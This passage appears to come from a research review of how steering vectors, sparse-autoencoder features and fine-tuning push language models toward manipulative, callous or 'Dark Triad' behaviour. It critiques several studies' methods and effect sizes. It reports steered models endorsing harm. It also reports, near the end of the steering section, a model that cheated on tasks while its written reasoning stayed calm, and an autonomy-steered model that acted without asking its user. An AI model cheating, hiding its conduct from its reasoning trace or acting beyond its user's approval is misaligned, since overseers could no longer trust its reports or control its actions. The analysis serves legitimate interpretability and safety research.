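Yang and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that larger models have more stable personalities and that smaller ones are more sensitive to background. But strong steering in several unrelated directions seems to have confused the small model about the answer options, and the result happened to resemble a dark personality. Relaxed family relations raised Machiavellianism far more than strained ones did, and communism and conservatism produced nearly the same profile. The "relaxed" scores are also close to what the model would get by exactly reversing its original choices. Reversal would turn an agreeableness score of 78.3 into 21.7, and the steered model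 scored 25.8.

The models' answers were also sensitive to steering strength. In one example, the large model changed its answer to a question when the strength reached 600, and changed back at 1,000. Yang and colleagues used 800 in their experiments. A "female" feature at a strength of 2,000 made the small model repeat the word "woman" over and over. A rise in Machiavellianism is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for random directions of the same strength.

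### Which layers?

Cintas and colleagues studied where personas separate most clearly in a model's activations. They fed statements from the Perez sets to Llama3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each, and kept the activation at the last token of each statement. Their 14 personas covered the Big Five, five ethical theories and four political views. They left out the Dark Triad sets, so the closest substitute is agreeableness, which is low in all three dark traits.

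The large differences between matching and non-matching statements appeared only in the final third of the layers. On a measure where 0 means that the two groups overlap and 1 that they are fully separate, agreeableness in Llama3 rose from 0.50 near the first layer to 0.79 at the last. Cintas and colleagues also identified which of the 4,096 numbers in each last-layer activation were most characteristic of each persona. All five personality traits shared 312 of these numbers, and each trait had between 62 and 209 to itself. Because of this overlap, it was harder to tell one trait from the others than to tell whether a statement showed that trait. When they searched all the personality statements for agreeableness, only 42% of those they picked out were about it. The Dark Triad traits have more in common than the Big Five do, so they may well be even harder to tell apart.

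Blas and colleagues found that steering worked best near the middle layers. This is compatible with these results, because the layer where a trait is easiest to detect need not be the best place to change it. A direction with excellent separation in layer 31 could detect a trait well but steer the model poorly, because almost no computation remains at the last layer. Steering there can alter the next word but has little chance to affect how the model interprets the situation.

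Token position also matters. Blas and colleagues steered at every token the model generated, and the effect weakened when they skipped tokens. The number of features in an SAE can affect whether it separates related concepts. In the larger Gemma model, Yang and colleagues found that an SAE with about 16,000 features mixed liberalism and conservatism at layers 9 and 20, while one with about 131,000 separated them at every layer they checked. If a search finds one feature for both manipulation and callousness, the SAE may be too small to distinguish them.

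### Describing, playing or having a trait

Blas and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a short essay about *Finding Nemo* and amplified a sadism vector partway through. The model then described Marlin, the devoted father fish, as a master manipulator who took pleasure in his son's suffering. The essay was unpleasant but did not harm its reader. It is consistent with the vector representing sadistic people as a topic, the performance of a sadistic character, or the model's own tendency to be cruel.

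None of the three methods of finding directions settles whether the model itself has the trait. Cintas and colleagues had models read statements, which requires only an understanding of what sort of person would make them. The "Tell me about yourself" format is in the first person, but the researchers supplied the words. With persona instructions, the model writes the replies, but in a role that someone else assigned.

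Models can recognize dark traits without adopting them. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Company You Keep* with 192 messages based on SD3 statements, in which a user describes manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic behavior and asks for approval. In one message, the user has told two friends what each said about the other and is now comforting both. The messages ranged from morally gray to seriously harmful. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next 80B each answered every message, and GPT-4o sorted the replies.

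The models challenged or corrected the user in 90.36% of replies and endorsed the behavior in 3.78%. The rest were ambivalent or refusals. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's classification on about 83% of a sample of 55, so the percentages are approximate. To correct a manipulative user, a model has to represent that the user is being manipulative, so its activations probably contain that information even when its reply is decent. Llama 3.3 70B, in which Berg and Lulla found their "Manipulation and control" feature, also corrected users most of the time. If such a feature became more active whenever a user described a nasty colleague, its activity would be a poor indicator of harmful behavior by the model.

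Qwen endorsed the user's behavior in 23% of its replies to the mildest messages and in none of its replies to the most serious ones. Qwen and Llama both praised the maturity of a user who regularly told their parents about their siblings' financial mistakes. Such praise is a failure, but it looks more like sycophancy than Machiavellianism. Henestrosa and colleagues measured only the replies, so their results do not show which directions were active. Correcting users also does not prove good character, because a manipulative model could disapprove of manipulation too.

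Researchers could distinguish the three possibilities by measuring the direction in situations where they come apart. The table shows what each would predict.

| Test | The direction represents the topic | It represents playing the part | It represents the model's own tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model criticizes a user's manipulation | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| The model writes a manipulator's lines at a user's request | Active | Active | Inactive |
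| The model manipulates a user with no instruction to do so | Active only if the model represents its own conduct as manipulation | Active only if the model has slipped into a role | Active |
| Researchers remove the direction | The model gets worse at recognizing manipulation | Its villains become unconvincing | It stops manipulating users but can still discuss and portray manipulation |

The first two tests are easy to run. Researchers could use the messages from Henestrosa and colleagues for the first if they measure activations separately while the model reads the message and while it writes the reply. The third is harder because it requires a model that sometimes manipulates people without being instructed to, and a way to detect when it does. Researchers could also improve the original contrast by making both sets of text about manipulation. One set would contain replies that manipulate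 the user, and the other would contain replies that explain or condemn the same tactic. Subtracting one set's activations from the other's would then remove much of the topic's effect, so the result would better reflect the conduct.

Playing a role and having a trait may not be fully separable in a language model. The helpful assistant is a character that developers train the model to produce, and a model that starts acting as a manipulator with a real user can harm that user. The practical difference is whether the behavior stays inside the fiction. A model that writes a swindler's dialogue on request and then gives the same user honest financial advice is playing a role. If the swindling carries over into the advice, the harm to the user is much the same whether researchers call the direction a role or a trait.

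## Does amplifying dark features change a model's choices or only its self-description?

Berg and Lulla ran the most detailed experiment on amplifying Dark Triad features in a model. This changed the model's answers to questionnaires and hypothetical situations, but most of what the study calls behavior consists of ratings from 1 to 5. Experiments with money games and simulated office tasks come closer to real choices. They show that steering can change what a model does, though mostly for traits such as altruism and autonomy, and that a model's words and choices don't always change together.

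### The experiment

Berg and Lulla steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two sets of three SAE features. The contrastive set contains the features that differed most between the model's dark and prosocial replies. The label-based set came from the keyword search and contains "Threats", "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

They amplified the contrastive features at weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and pushed them in the opposite direction at −0.4. They used the label-based features only at 0.4. For comparison, they ran the model without steering, and with a prompt telling it that it was a deeply Machiavellian person who manipulates others for personal gain. They ran each of the six conditions five times.

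Besides the SD3 and an empathy questionnaire, the model answered 12 vignettes that Berg and Lulla wrote about exploitation, deception, callousness, aggression and grandiosity. A higher score means a darker choice. It also answered 20 moral dilemmas in ten pairs. In the congruent version of each pair, the harmful act is wrong on every standard view, and in the incongruent version it would serve a greater good. One pair, for example, is about traveling back in time to kill either a petty criminal or Hitler. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as endorsing the harm. (In a further test, a game about lying, the model responded identically in every condition.)

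| Condition | Vignettes (1–5) | SD3 (1–5) | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrastive features, +0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrastive features, +0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrastive features, −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Label-based features, +0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

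Both sets of features raised the SD3 score, but only the contrastive set raised the vignette score. Berg and Lulla conclude that label-based features change the model's description of itself, while contrastive features also change its behavior. This interpretation is less secure than the scores, which are reproducible. When Berg and Lulla repeated the main conditions with less randomness in the model's word choice, the contrastive features gave 2.06 on the vignettes and 3.27 on the SD3, and the label-based features gave 1.33 and 2.93.

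### What the vignette score measures

The model answered the vignettes under the same instruction as the SD3, which said that it was taking a personality questionnaire and must respond with a single digit. The contrast between "self-report" and "behavior" is therefore between two kinds of questionnaire item, one about general attitudes and the other about imagined situations. The items about imagined situations may well predict behavior better, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that specific questions predicted models' behavior better than broad ones. But the model still only rates an action, with no consequences for anyone.

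Most of the change also comes from four of the 12 vignettes. The average rose by 0.77, or about 9.2 points in total, and these four account for 7.0 of those points. In them, the model became more willing to make recognizably dark choices: to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (from 2.0 to 4.0), take credit for a team's work (2.0 to 4.0), let a profitable misunderstanding stand (2.0 to 3.6) and retaliate after a public insult (2.0 to 3.4). The other eight vignettes, including the two about deception, moved by less than 0.3 points on average, and the overall score of 2.15 is still on the decent side of the scale.

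Berg and Lulla report the vignette result as an effect size of d = 10.62. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. In research on people, that spread is the variation from person to person, and a d of 0.8 is conventionally large. Here it is the variation between repeated runs of one model on the same 12 questions, which is tiny:

d ≈ (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

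Less randomness in the model's answers would shrink the spread and increase d, even if the shift stayed the same. This is why the Machiavellian prompt has a d of 107. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026), steering a Qwen model toward autonomy increased the number of actions it took without asking the user from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. That sevenfold increase has a d of only 1.01, because the spread there is the variation across 50 scenarios. Berg and Lulla's d shows that the shift is not run-to-run noise, but 0.77 points better describes its size.

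They also chose the number of features and the weight by trying several combinations on the SD3 and the vignettes, then reported results on those same two tests. The chosen combination had raised both scores by 0.75 in the trial runs. They did not use the dilemmas or the empathy questionnaire in that search, so those two are the fairer tests.

The prompted model scored 4.83 on the vignettes, far above any steered model, which poses a problem for the interpretation. Berg and Lulla suggest that prompting changes the model's stated identity, while steering changes its underlying decisions more selectively. Their evidence is that the prompted model endorsed harm in 40% of congruent dilemmas and the steered one in 48%, a difference of four answers across ten dilemmas and five runs. But if a prompted model can score high on the vignettes by playing a stated identity, a steered model could be doing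 the same.

A simpler explanation is that steering made the model more likely to answer "4". Every dilemma in which the steered model endorsed harm got a score of exactly 4, and two of the four vignettes that changed most ended at exactly 4. On the empathy questionnaire, its ratings for caring about others fell from 5.00 to 4.00 in every run, while its callousness ratings rose toward 4. Answering 4 to every item on the SD3 would give a score of about 3.6, and the steered score also moved toward that value. This tendency can't fully explain the results, because the deception vignettes stayed at 1 and some dilemmas barely moved. Reversing the scale or asking the model to choose between two described actions could test the explanation.

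### Empathy and moral dilemmas

Berg and Lulla split the empathy questionnaire's affective resonance scale into a prosocial half, about caring and wanting to help, and a callous half, about disregard for others' feelings. They did not split the affective dissonance scale, which covers responses such as pleasure at someone's pain.

| Condition | Cognitive empathy | Prosocial concern | Callousness | Affective dissonance |
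|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.92 | 5.00 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Contrastive features, +0.2 | 3.67 | 4.57 | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| Contrastive features, +0.4 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 2.33 |
| Contrastive features, −0.4 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 2.10 | 1.17 |
| Label-based features, +0.4 | 3.80 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.93 |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.27 | 1.83 | 5.00 | 4.42 |

Berg and Lulla interpret the contrastive result as a match for the empathy split in the human Dark Triad. Cognitive empathy did change least, falling by 0.42 while the other scales moved by between 1.00 and 1.96. But the scores varied so little between runs that this fall has a d of about 10, nearly as large as the main effect on the vignettes. It is inconsistent to treat a d of that size as enormous on the vignettes and still call cognitive empathy "intact". The label-based features preserved cognitive empathy better, lowering it by only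 0.12 while raising callousness by 1.23, but they left prosocial concern at its maximum.

All these numbers are the model's ratings of itself, including those for how well it reads emotions. The Machiavellian prompt raised the cognitive score to 4.27, but there is no reason to think it made the model better at reading people. A proper test would give the steered model stories or conversations and ask what the characters feel.

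In the dilemmas, label-based features raised harm endorsement about as much as contrastive ones did, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that only contrastive features affect decisions. If rating a vignette counts as behavior, rating a dilemma should too, in which case both sets of features changed behavior.

Suppressing the contrastive features also raised harm endorsement, to 40% and 36%. If these features controlled an antisocial tendency, suppressing them should have reduced harm endorsement or left it unchanged. Narcissism and callousness also rose in both directions. The published averages imply a narcissism score of 3.03 without steering, which rose to 3.39 when Berg and Lulla amplified the features and to 3.47 when they suppressed them. The simplest explanation is that strong enough steering in either direction makes the model less likely to give the answers its safety training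 taught it. But some effects depend on the direction. Machiavellianism rose from 3.00 to 3.56 with amplification and fell to 2.64 with suppression, and psychopathy rose from 1.65 to 3.00 and fell to 1.43.

At the lower weight of 0.2, endorsement doubled in the incongruent dilemmas and stayed flat in the congruent ones. This shift toward accepting harm for a greater good is not especially dark. It took a weight of 0.4 for the model to accept harm just as often in the congruent dilemmas, where there was little justification for it.

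Berg and Lulla sort the ten dilemma pairs into three groups. Two pairs, about abortion and a shooting at a border, drew harmful answers even without steering. Three changed under the contrastive features at 0.4, and five were "immune" in every condition. If five of the ten were immune, the rate of harmful answers could not exceed 50% in any condition, yet it reached 56% with the label-based features on the incongruent versions. Unless some answers were missing, at least three answers endorsed harm in a supposedly immune dilemma.

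They also suggest that in the three dilemmas that changed, the harmful act benefits the person doing it. This fits hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. It fits exploiting a child's labor less well, since the justification in that pair is either teaching the child about money or feeding the family.

### Choosing features by label or by contrast

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives independent support for distrusting feature labels. It distinguishes input features, which respond to certain words in a text, from output features, which make certain words more likely in the reply, and finds that few features do both. In Google's Gemma-2 models, amplifying a feature that responds to the word "primary" did nothing at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Amplifying a feature for hair, by contrast, made the model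 write fluent sentences that mentioned hair. A feature labeled "Narcissistic" may likewise respond to narcissism in a text without making the model act narcissistically.

But contrastive selection has the same weakness, since it also selects features by their activity, not their effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering across several tasks and steering methods.

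Arad and colleagues instead amplify each feature once on a neutral prompt, such as "In my experience,", and check whether the words associated with it become more likely. Dropping the features that failed this check made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the best filtered features, and Berg and Lulla's prompt also far outperformed their steering. The benchmark measures whether a model writes about a concept, so it is of little use for finding features that change decisions.

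The comparison between the two sets was also uneven. The scores in Berg and Lulla's trial runs match those of the contrastive features, and they report no separate trial runs for the label-based ones. A weight of 0.4 may have a moderate effect on one feature and a weak effect on another, so the label-based features might have changed the vignettes at a higher weight. With only three features in each set, the result could also depend on which labels matched the keywords. The results are reasonable evidence that these two sets differ, but weak evidence that finding features by contrast reaches "deeper" than finding them by label.

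### Three mechanisms or one larger push?

Berg and Lulla also amplified each contrastive feature alone at 0.4.

| Feature | Vignettes | Change | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and control | 1.57 | +0.19 | 30% | 36% |
| Disregard for societal expectations | 1.72 | +0.34 | 20% | 30% |
| Acting without consequences | 1.70 | +0.32 | 36% | 50% |
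| All three | 2.15 | +0.77 | 48% | 50% |

The combined change is 0.77, which is less than the 0.85 total of the individual changes. The paper incorrectly says that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, and describes it as synergy, meaning that the features do more together than separately.

The features look synergistic in two vignettes, one about letting a profitable misunderstanding stand and one about retaliating after an insult. Scores on both changed a lot under the combination but stayed near their starting values under each feature alone. The combination's total effect is still smaller than the sum of the features' separate effects, so the same must be true of the other vignettes taken together.

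Even the results on those two vignettes may not require a special interaction between features. If the three feature directions are at right angles, amplifying all of them produces a push about 1.7 (√3) times as long as amplifying one. In this experiment, the effect grew faster than the push. Doubling the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made the change in vignette score three and a half times as large, from 0.22 to 0.77. A model that has to answer in whole digits may also stay at 2 until the push is strong enough and then jump to 4. To tell an interaction from the effect of a longer push, Berg and Lulla would need to amplify one feature until its push is as long as the combined one.

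Each feature reportedly had a different effect. Amplifying "Manipulation and control" changed the model's answers to the vignettes about exploitation and made it accept child labor and smothering a baby to avoid capture. "Acting without consequences" made it more likely to ignore bullying, retaliate and hide a disease. "Disregard for societal expectations" supposedly only strengthened harmful answers the model already gave.

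The percentages make these profiles look less distinct. "Disregard for societal expectations" raised incongruent harm from 20% to 30%, or five extra answers out of 50, although it supposedly added no new harmful choices. If the five immune dilemmas were in fact immune, "Acting without consequences" could have reached 50% only by changing answers to the incongruent versions of all three sensitive dilemmas, including the two credited to "Manipulation and control". The features probably differ somewhat, but three partly overlapping sets of answers are weak evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

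### The missing comparison

Berg and Lulla report no runs with randomly chosen features, which is the biggest gap in the experiment because random steering can make a model look less safe. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), amplifying a random feature with no known connection to harm reduced refusals to nearly zero, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The steering seems to have broken the model's usual way of refusing. Something similar could explain why harm endorsement rose in the dilemmas whether Berg and Lulla amplified or suppressed features. This is less likely to explain the vignette results, where suppressing the contrastive features and amplifying the label-based ones both left the score at 1.33.

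Beating random features would show that the choice of direction matters, but not that the direction deserves its name. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, add a stricter comparison, with a vector built in the same way for a rival trait. For a target trait t, they calculate

specificity = (score for t under t's own vector) − (score for t under the rival's vector)

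Suppose a Machiavellianism vector raises a model's manipulation score from 20 to 50, and a psychopathy vector raises it from 20 to 48. Both would raise the score far more than a random vector, but their effects differ by only 2 points (the specificity), so nearly all the effect comes from something the two vectors share.

Xu and Sun compared prompts with steering vectors for two rival ethical theories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The theories were Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. When a prompt asked for one theory, the model used that theory more and the other less, but the vectors for the two theories had nearly the same effect. At the highest strength in the main experiment, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical replies in between a twentieth and a third of pairs.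 Only 5–8% of each vector (by squared length) distinguished one theory from the other, and most of the rest corresponded to a general instruction to apply some ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did have distinct effects, so the method can work for other contrasts.

A good comparison for Berg and Lulla's dark persona would be a persona who is rude and reckless but never exploits anyone. If features found with that persona raised exploitation in the vignettes just as much, "Manipulation and control" would be a misleading name for what the first feature does.

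### Scoring what the model does

An early attempt to steer a model's actions used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which each available action is labeled with its consequences. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), a player's power score is the sum of its influence through physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social standing, while separate scores count ethical violations and harm to others. The benchmark shares a name with the personality trait but doesn't measure it directly, since a player could gain a lot of power honestly.

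In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) trained small additional matrices to shift the activations of two Llama 2 chat models along directions for immorality and power-seeking, rather than adding a fixed vector. They then had the models play 30 of the games.

| Model | Direction of change | Game points | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toward the traits | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
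| | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| | Away from the traits | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Toward the traits | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| | Away from the traits | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Pushing the models away from immorality and power worked fairly well at both sizes. Pushing toward them had almost no effect on the larger model. The smaller one became more immoral but earned fewer points, which looks more like poorer play than Machiavellian calculation. These models are old and small, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current ones, but the experiment scored a long series of moves, which Berg and Lulla's vignettes do not.

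In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared a steered model's moves with its explanations of them. They built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its replies to 50 moral dilemmas under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. The model then played money games, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each reply was. In the Dictator Game, where one player has $100 and can give any of it to another, the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Because the vector came from general dilemmas rather than the game, this is good evidence that a persona vector can change a choice.

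In other games, the model's words did not match its choices. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay back. Strong altruism steering tripled the altruism ratings but increased the payment by only half. In a Trust Game with a partner who had earlier kept everything, steering with a forgiveness vector raised the forgiveness ratings, but the model sent less money. In its explanations, it talked about slowly rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious sum of around $30. That might be a sensible way to forgive someone, but the ratings alone would have led a reader to expect larger transfers.

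Weak steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering increased its offers in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may not represent selfishness as the opposite of altruism. The starting point also limits the effect, since a model that gives away only $15 has little room to become more selfish.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more generous model than Berg and Lulla did and included controls that Berg and Lulla lack. With no persona in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4% of its money in the Dictator Game. Calling it a "selfish decision maker" reduced this to 22.1%, and calling it "generous" raised it to 49.1%. The two persona prompts differed by only one word, which made the contrast much cleaner than one between a villain and a saint. They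 kept the SAE features that differed consistently between the two personas across nine versions of these prompts.

Replacing the values of one group of features with their values from the "selfish" prompt while the model processed the "generous" prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen features reduced it by only 0.6 points. The comparison is good but not perfect, because the two replacements may have changed the activations by different amounts.

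A steering vector made from these features also changed the model's choices in games that were not used to find them. In a Trust Game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity, and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. The same vector had almost no effect on three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply raise or lower every number, although the model may have memorized the puzzle answers, which would make them hard to change. "Altruism" may still be the wrong name for what the vector controls. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player can reject the other's offer and leave both with nothing, steering toward generosity increased the smallest offer the model would accept. An altruist would accept less, so a preference for equal splits fits the results better.

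Yap built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and attitude to risk, and scored 1,800 runs in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. All five vectors mainly affected whether the model acted on its own or asked the user. Although the risk and tool-use directions were nearly at right angles and both traits were about equally easy to detect, the tool-use vector produced new actions, while the risk vector only made the model do less. Directions that detect their traits about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they control the model's behavior.

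Questionnaires can even wrongly predict the direction in which a model's behavior changes. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents describing AI users as either exploitative or helpful. The copy trained on the exploitative descriptions had the highest Dark Triad scores of those they trained and reported much less trust in people, yet it sent strangers more money in a Trust Game than the original model did. It still sent less than the copy trained on the helpful descriptions, so its answers were misleading only in the comparison with the original. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the same training made the model send less than the original, as the questionnaire would suggest.

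A model's choices can also change without any sign in its text. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had amplified a "desperate" direction in one of its models. The model cheated more often on its tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

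## Does training on Dark Triad questionnaire answers make a model antisocial?

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation. Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models only on extreme answers to Dark Triad questionnaires. The models then gave darker answers on tests they weren't trained on, including moral dilemmas. But every answer was a number or a choice between two options, which is weak evidence of how the models would treat a user. Lulla and colleagues' claim that the models resemble people with the same traits is less well supported.

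### The human study

Lulla and colleagues first studied 318 people online, 277 of whom had complete data. The participants answered the SD3 and the 36-item empathy questionnaire, judged moral dilemmas, and completed a sender-receiver task, in which an informed player can lie to another about payoffs. They also played three games about risk and strategy, including one in which they pumped up a virtual balloon that could burst.

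The researchers then tried to predict each person's SD3 scores from all the other measures, using a form of regression that drops predictors that add little. They checked the predictions on people they had left out when fitting the regression:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

An R² of 1 means the regression predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse than that.

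| Score | R² on left-out people | Main predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | .54 | Lower affective empathy |
| Overall SD3 | .30 | Lower affective empathy |
| Machiavellianism | .26 | Lower affective empathy, more harm endorsed in incongruent dilemmas |
| Narcissism | −.09 | None that helped with left-out people |

The narcissism regression had no predictive power, so its individual predictors are probably mostly noise. The psychopathy regression predicted well, but it kept only the two affective empathy scales, age and gender, and dropped all the games and dilemmas. It therefore mostly predicts one questionnaire from another that asks about similar things, and it doesn't identify any behavior linked to psychopathy that we could look for in a model.

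Lulla and colleagues also drew a network of the SD3 and empathy scales, linking scales that remain correlated after accounting for the others. They wanted to replicate the earlier finding that affective dissonance, such as pleasure at others' pain, is the main link among the dark traits. In their network, the most central scale was affective resonance, or compassion, with a total link strength of 1.21, compared with 1.07 for psychopathy and 1.00 for affective dissonance. They still describe dissonance as the central deficit and call the result a replication. The network doesn't support this, but the regressions give it some support, since dissonance was the strongest predictor of psychopathy and of the overall SD3 score.

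### Training on extreme answers

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" version of each, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example contained a question about how the model would respond to a questionnaire statement and a one-sentence answer saying it would strongly agree or strongly disagree. Lulla and colleagues always chose the answer that gave the highest score on the trait.

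The Machiavellianism set had 36 statements from the MACH-IV and a newer 16-item scale. The narcissism set had 40 from the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, and the psychopathy set had 64 from the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. For the OpenAI models, the researchers had to drop 20 psychopathy statements that broke the company's usage rules. A fourth set combined all three, for about 140 statements. The researchers modified some statements so that half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", because otherwise a model could have learned to agree with everything.

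Each dark set had a "light" counterpart with the same statements and the opposite answers. Training seven models on each of the four dark and four light sets produced 56 versions, and each took the tests five times. The light versions are a good control because they had the same amount of training in the same format, so any difference between the dark and light versions must come from the content of the answers.

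The light models averaged 1.89 on the SD3, compared with 2.73 for the original models, and the dark models scored well above the original average. Lulla had less success with prompts. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Lulla told Crable that very prosocial prompts leave a model "just kind of neutral". Fine-tuning may work better than prompting for making a model more prosocial, although a model can reject every nasty statement on the SD3 without being especially kind.

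The system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) makes the results harder to interpret. Lulla and colleagues used it to tell the models that they simulate personality profiles for research and should emulate the behavior patterns that go with specific traits. This was meant to stop the models from sticking too closely to the training answers, but it also instructs the models to generalize in the way the study set out to measure. The prompt names no trait, so it can't by itself explain the dark answers. Together with the training answers, though, it amounts to a request to work out what sort of person gives these answers and then play that person.

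### Higher scores on every dark trait

The table shows the average SD3 scores across the seven models.

| Training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Some SD3 items closely paraphrase items in the training questionnaires. Lulla and colleagues stress that the SD3 shares no items with those questionnaires, so the models could not have memorized the answers, but this is true only of the exact wording. In the list that PsyToolkit reproduces, one SD3 statement is "I enjoy having sex with people I hardly know", and the psychopathy training set has "I like to have sex with people I barely know". SD3 statements about disliking the center of attention, being embarrassed by compliments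 and never having been in trouble with the law also have close matches in the training data.

Paraphrases can't account for the whole effect, so the models must have learned something broader than the statements they were trained on. Two of the nine narcissism statements closely match statements in the narcissism training set. Moving both answers by two full points would raise the narcissism score by 4/9, or about 0.44, but it rose by 1.04. The Machiavellianism set is even better evidence, because it raised psychopathy by 1.70 points despite containing nothing about casual sex, arrests or dangerous situations.

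Whatever they picked up was not very specific to the trait. Training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did. Xu and Sun's specificity measure, which compares the effect of a trait's own vector with that of a rival's, works for training sets too:

- Machiavellianism, with psychopathy as the rival: 4.22 − 3.96 = 0.26
- Narcissism, with Machiavellianism as the rival: 3.69 − 3.60 = 0.09
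- Psychopathy, with Machiavellianism as the rival: 3.58 − 3.86 = −0.28

These differences are much smaller than the overall increases of about one to one and a half points. The models seem to have learned roughly the same thing from all four dark sets.

Every dark version also scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers trained. Lulla and colleagues suggest that this may be a default strategic profile in language models. A simpler explanation is that the original models already scored highest on that trait, as people do. The Machiavellianism scale is also the only one of the three with no reverse-scored statements, so any leftover tendency to agree inflates it most. A model that strongly agreed with everything would score 5.00 on Machiavellianism, 4.11 on psychopathy and 3.67 on narcissism. The models trained on Machiavellianism and on psychopathy both scored in this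 order. Agreement can't be the main cause of the dark models' high scores, because the light models had equally balanced training and their scores fell, but it could easily determine which of three similar scores is highest.

Psychopathy rose the most under all four sets. Lulla and colleagues tentatively attribute this to safety training that suppresses psychopathic personas without removing them. Psychopathy also started about half a point lower than the other traits, so it had further to rise. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

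After training on psychopathy, psychopathy scores varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 1.27 on a five-point scale. Some models probably changed a great deal and others hardly at all. The significance tests treat repeated runs as independent observations, although they come from only seven original models, so the very small p-values are weaker evidence than they appear that the result extends to other models.

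### Less empathy and more harm

Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuning study and Berg and Lulla's steering study score affective dissonance in opposite directions. A high score is healthy in the fine-tuning study but means enjoying other people's suffering in the steering study. Subtracting a score from 6 converts it to the other scale. The original models' 4.64 in the fine-tuning study becomes 1.36, close to the 1.25 that Berg and Lulla report for Llama without steering.

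| Training set | Cognitive empathy | Affective dissonance, as reported | Affective dissonance, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 4.64 | 1.36 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.63 | 2.39 | 3.61 |
| Narcissism | 4.16 | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| Psychopathy | 3.84 | 2.89 | 3.11 |

Compassion also fell, from a starting score of 4.53, but it changed less than dissonance did. Lulla and colleagues note that the training data never told the models to reject empathy, though some of the psychopathy answers come close, such as strongly disagreeing with statements about feeling sorry for a homeless person or feeling guilty about hurting others. But the largest change in dissonance came from the Machiavellianism set, which has no statements about enjoying anyone's pain. A model trained on that set has to generalize from "lying is fine and people are selfish" to "I enjoy it when others suffer". That is a considerable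 leap, and a psychologically crude one, since people can be cold and strategic without enjoying others' suffering.

In the dilemmas, the models said whether the harmful action should be taken. The table shows how often they endorsed it.

| Training set | Congruent (no good reason for the harm) | Incongruent (harm serves a greater good) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% |
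| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% |

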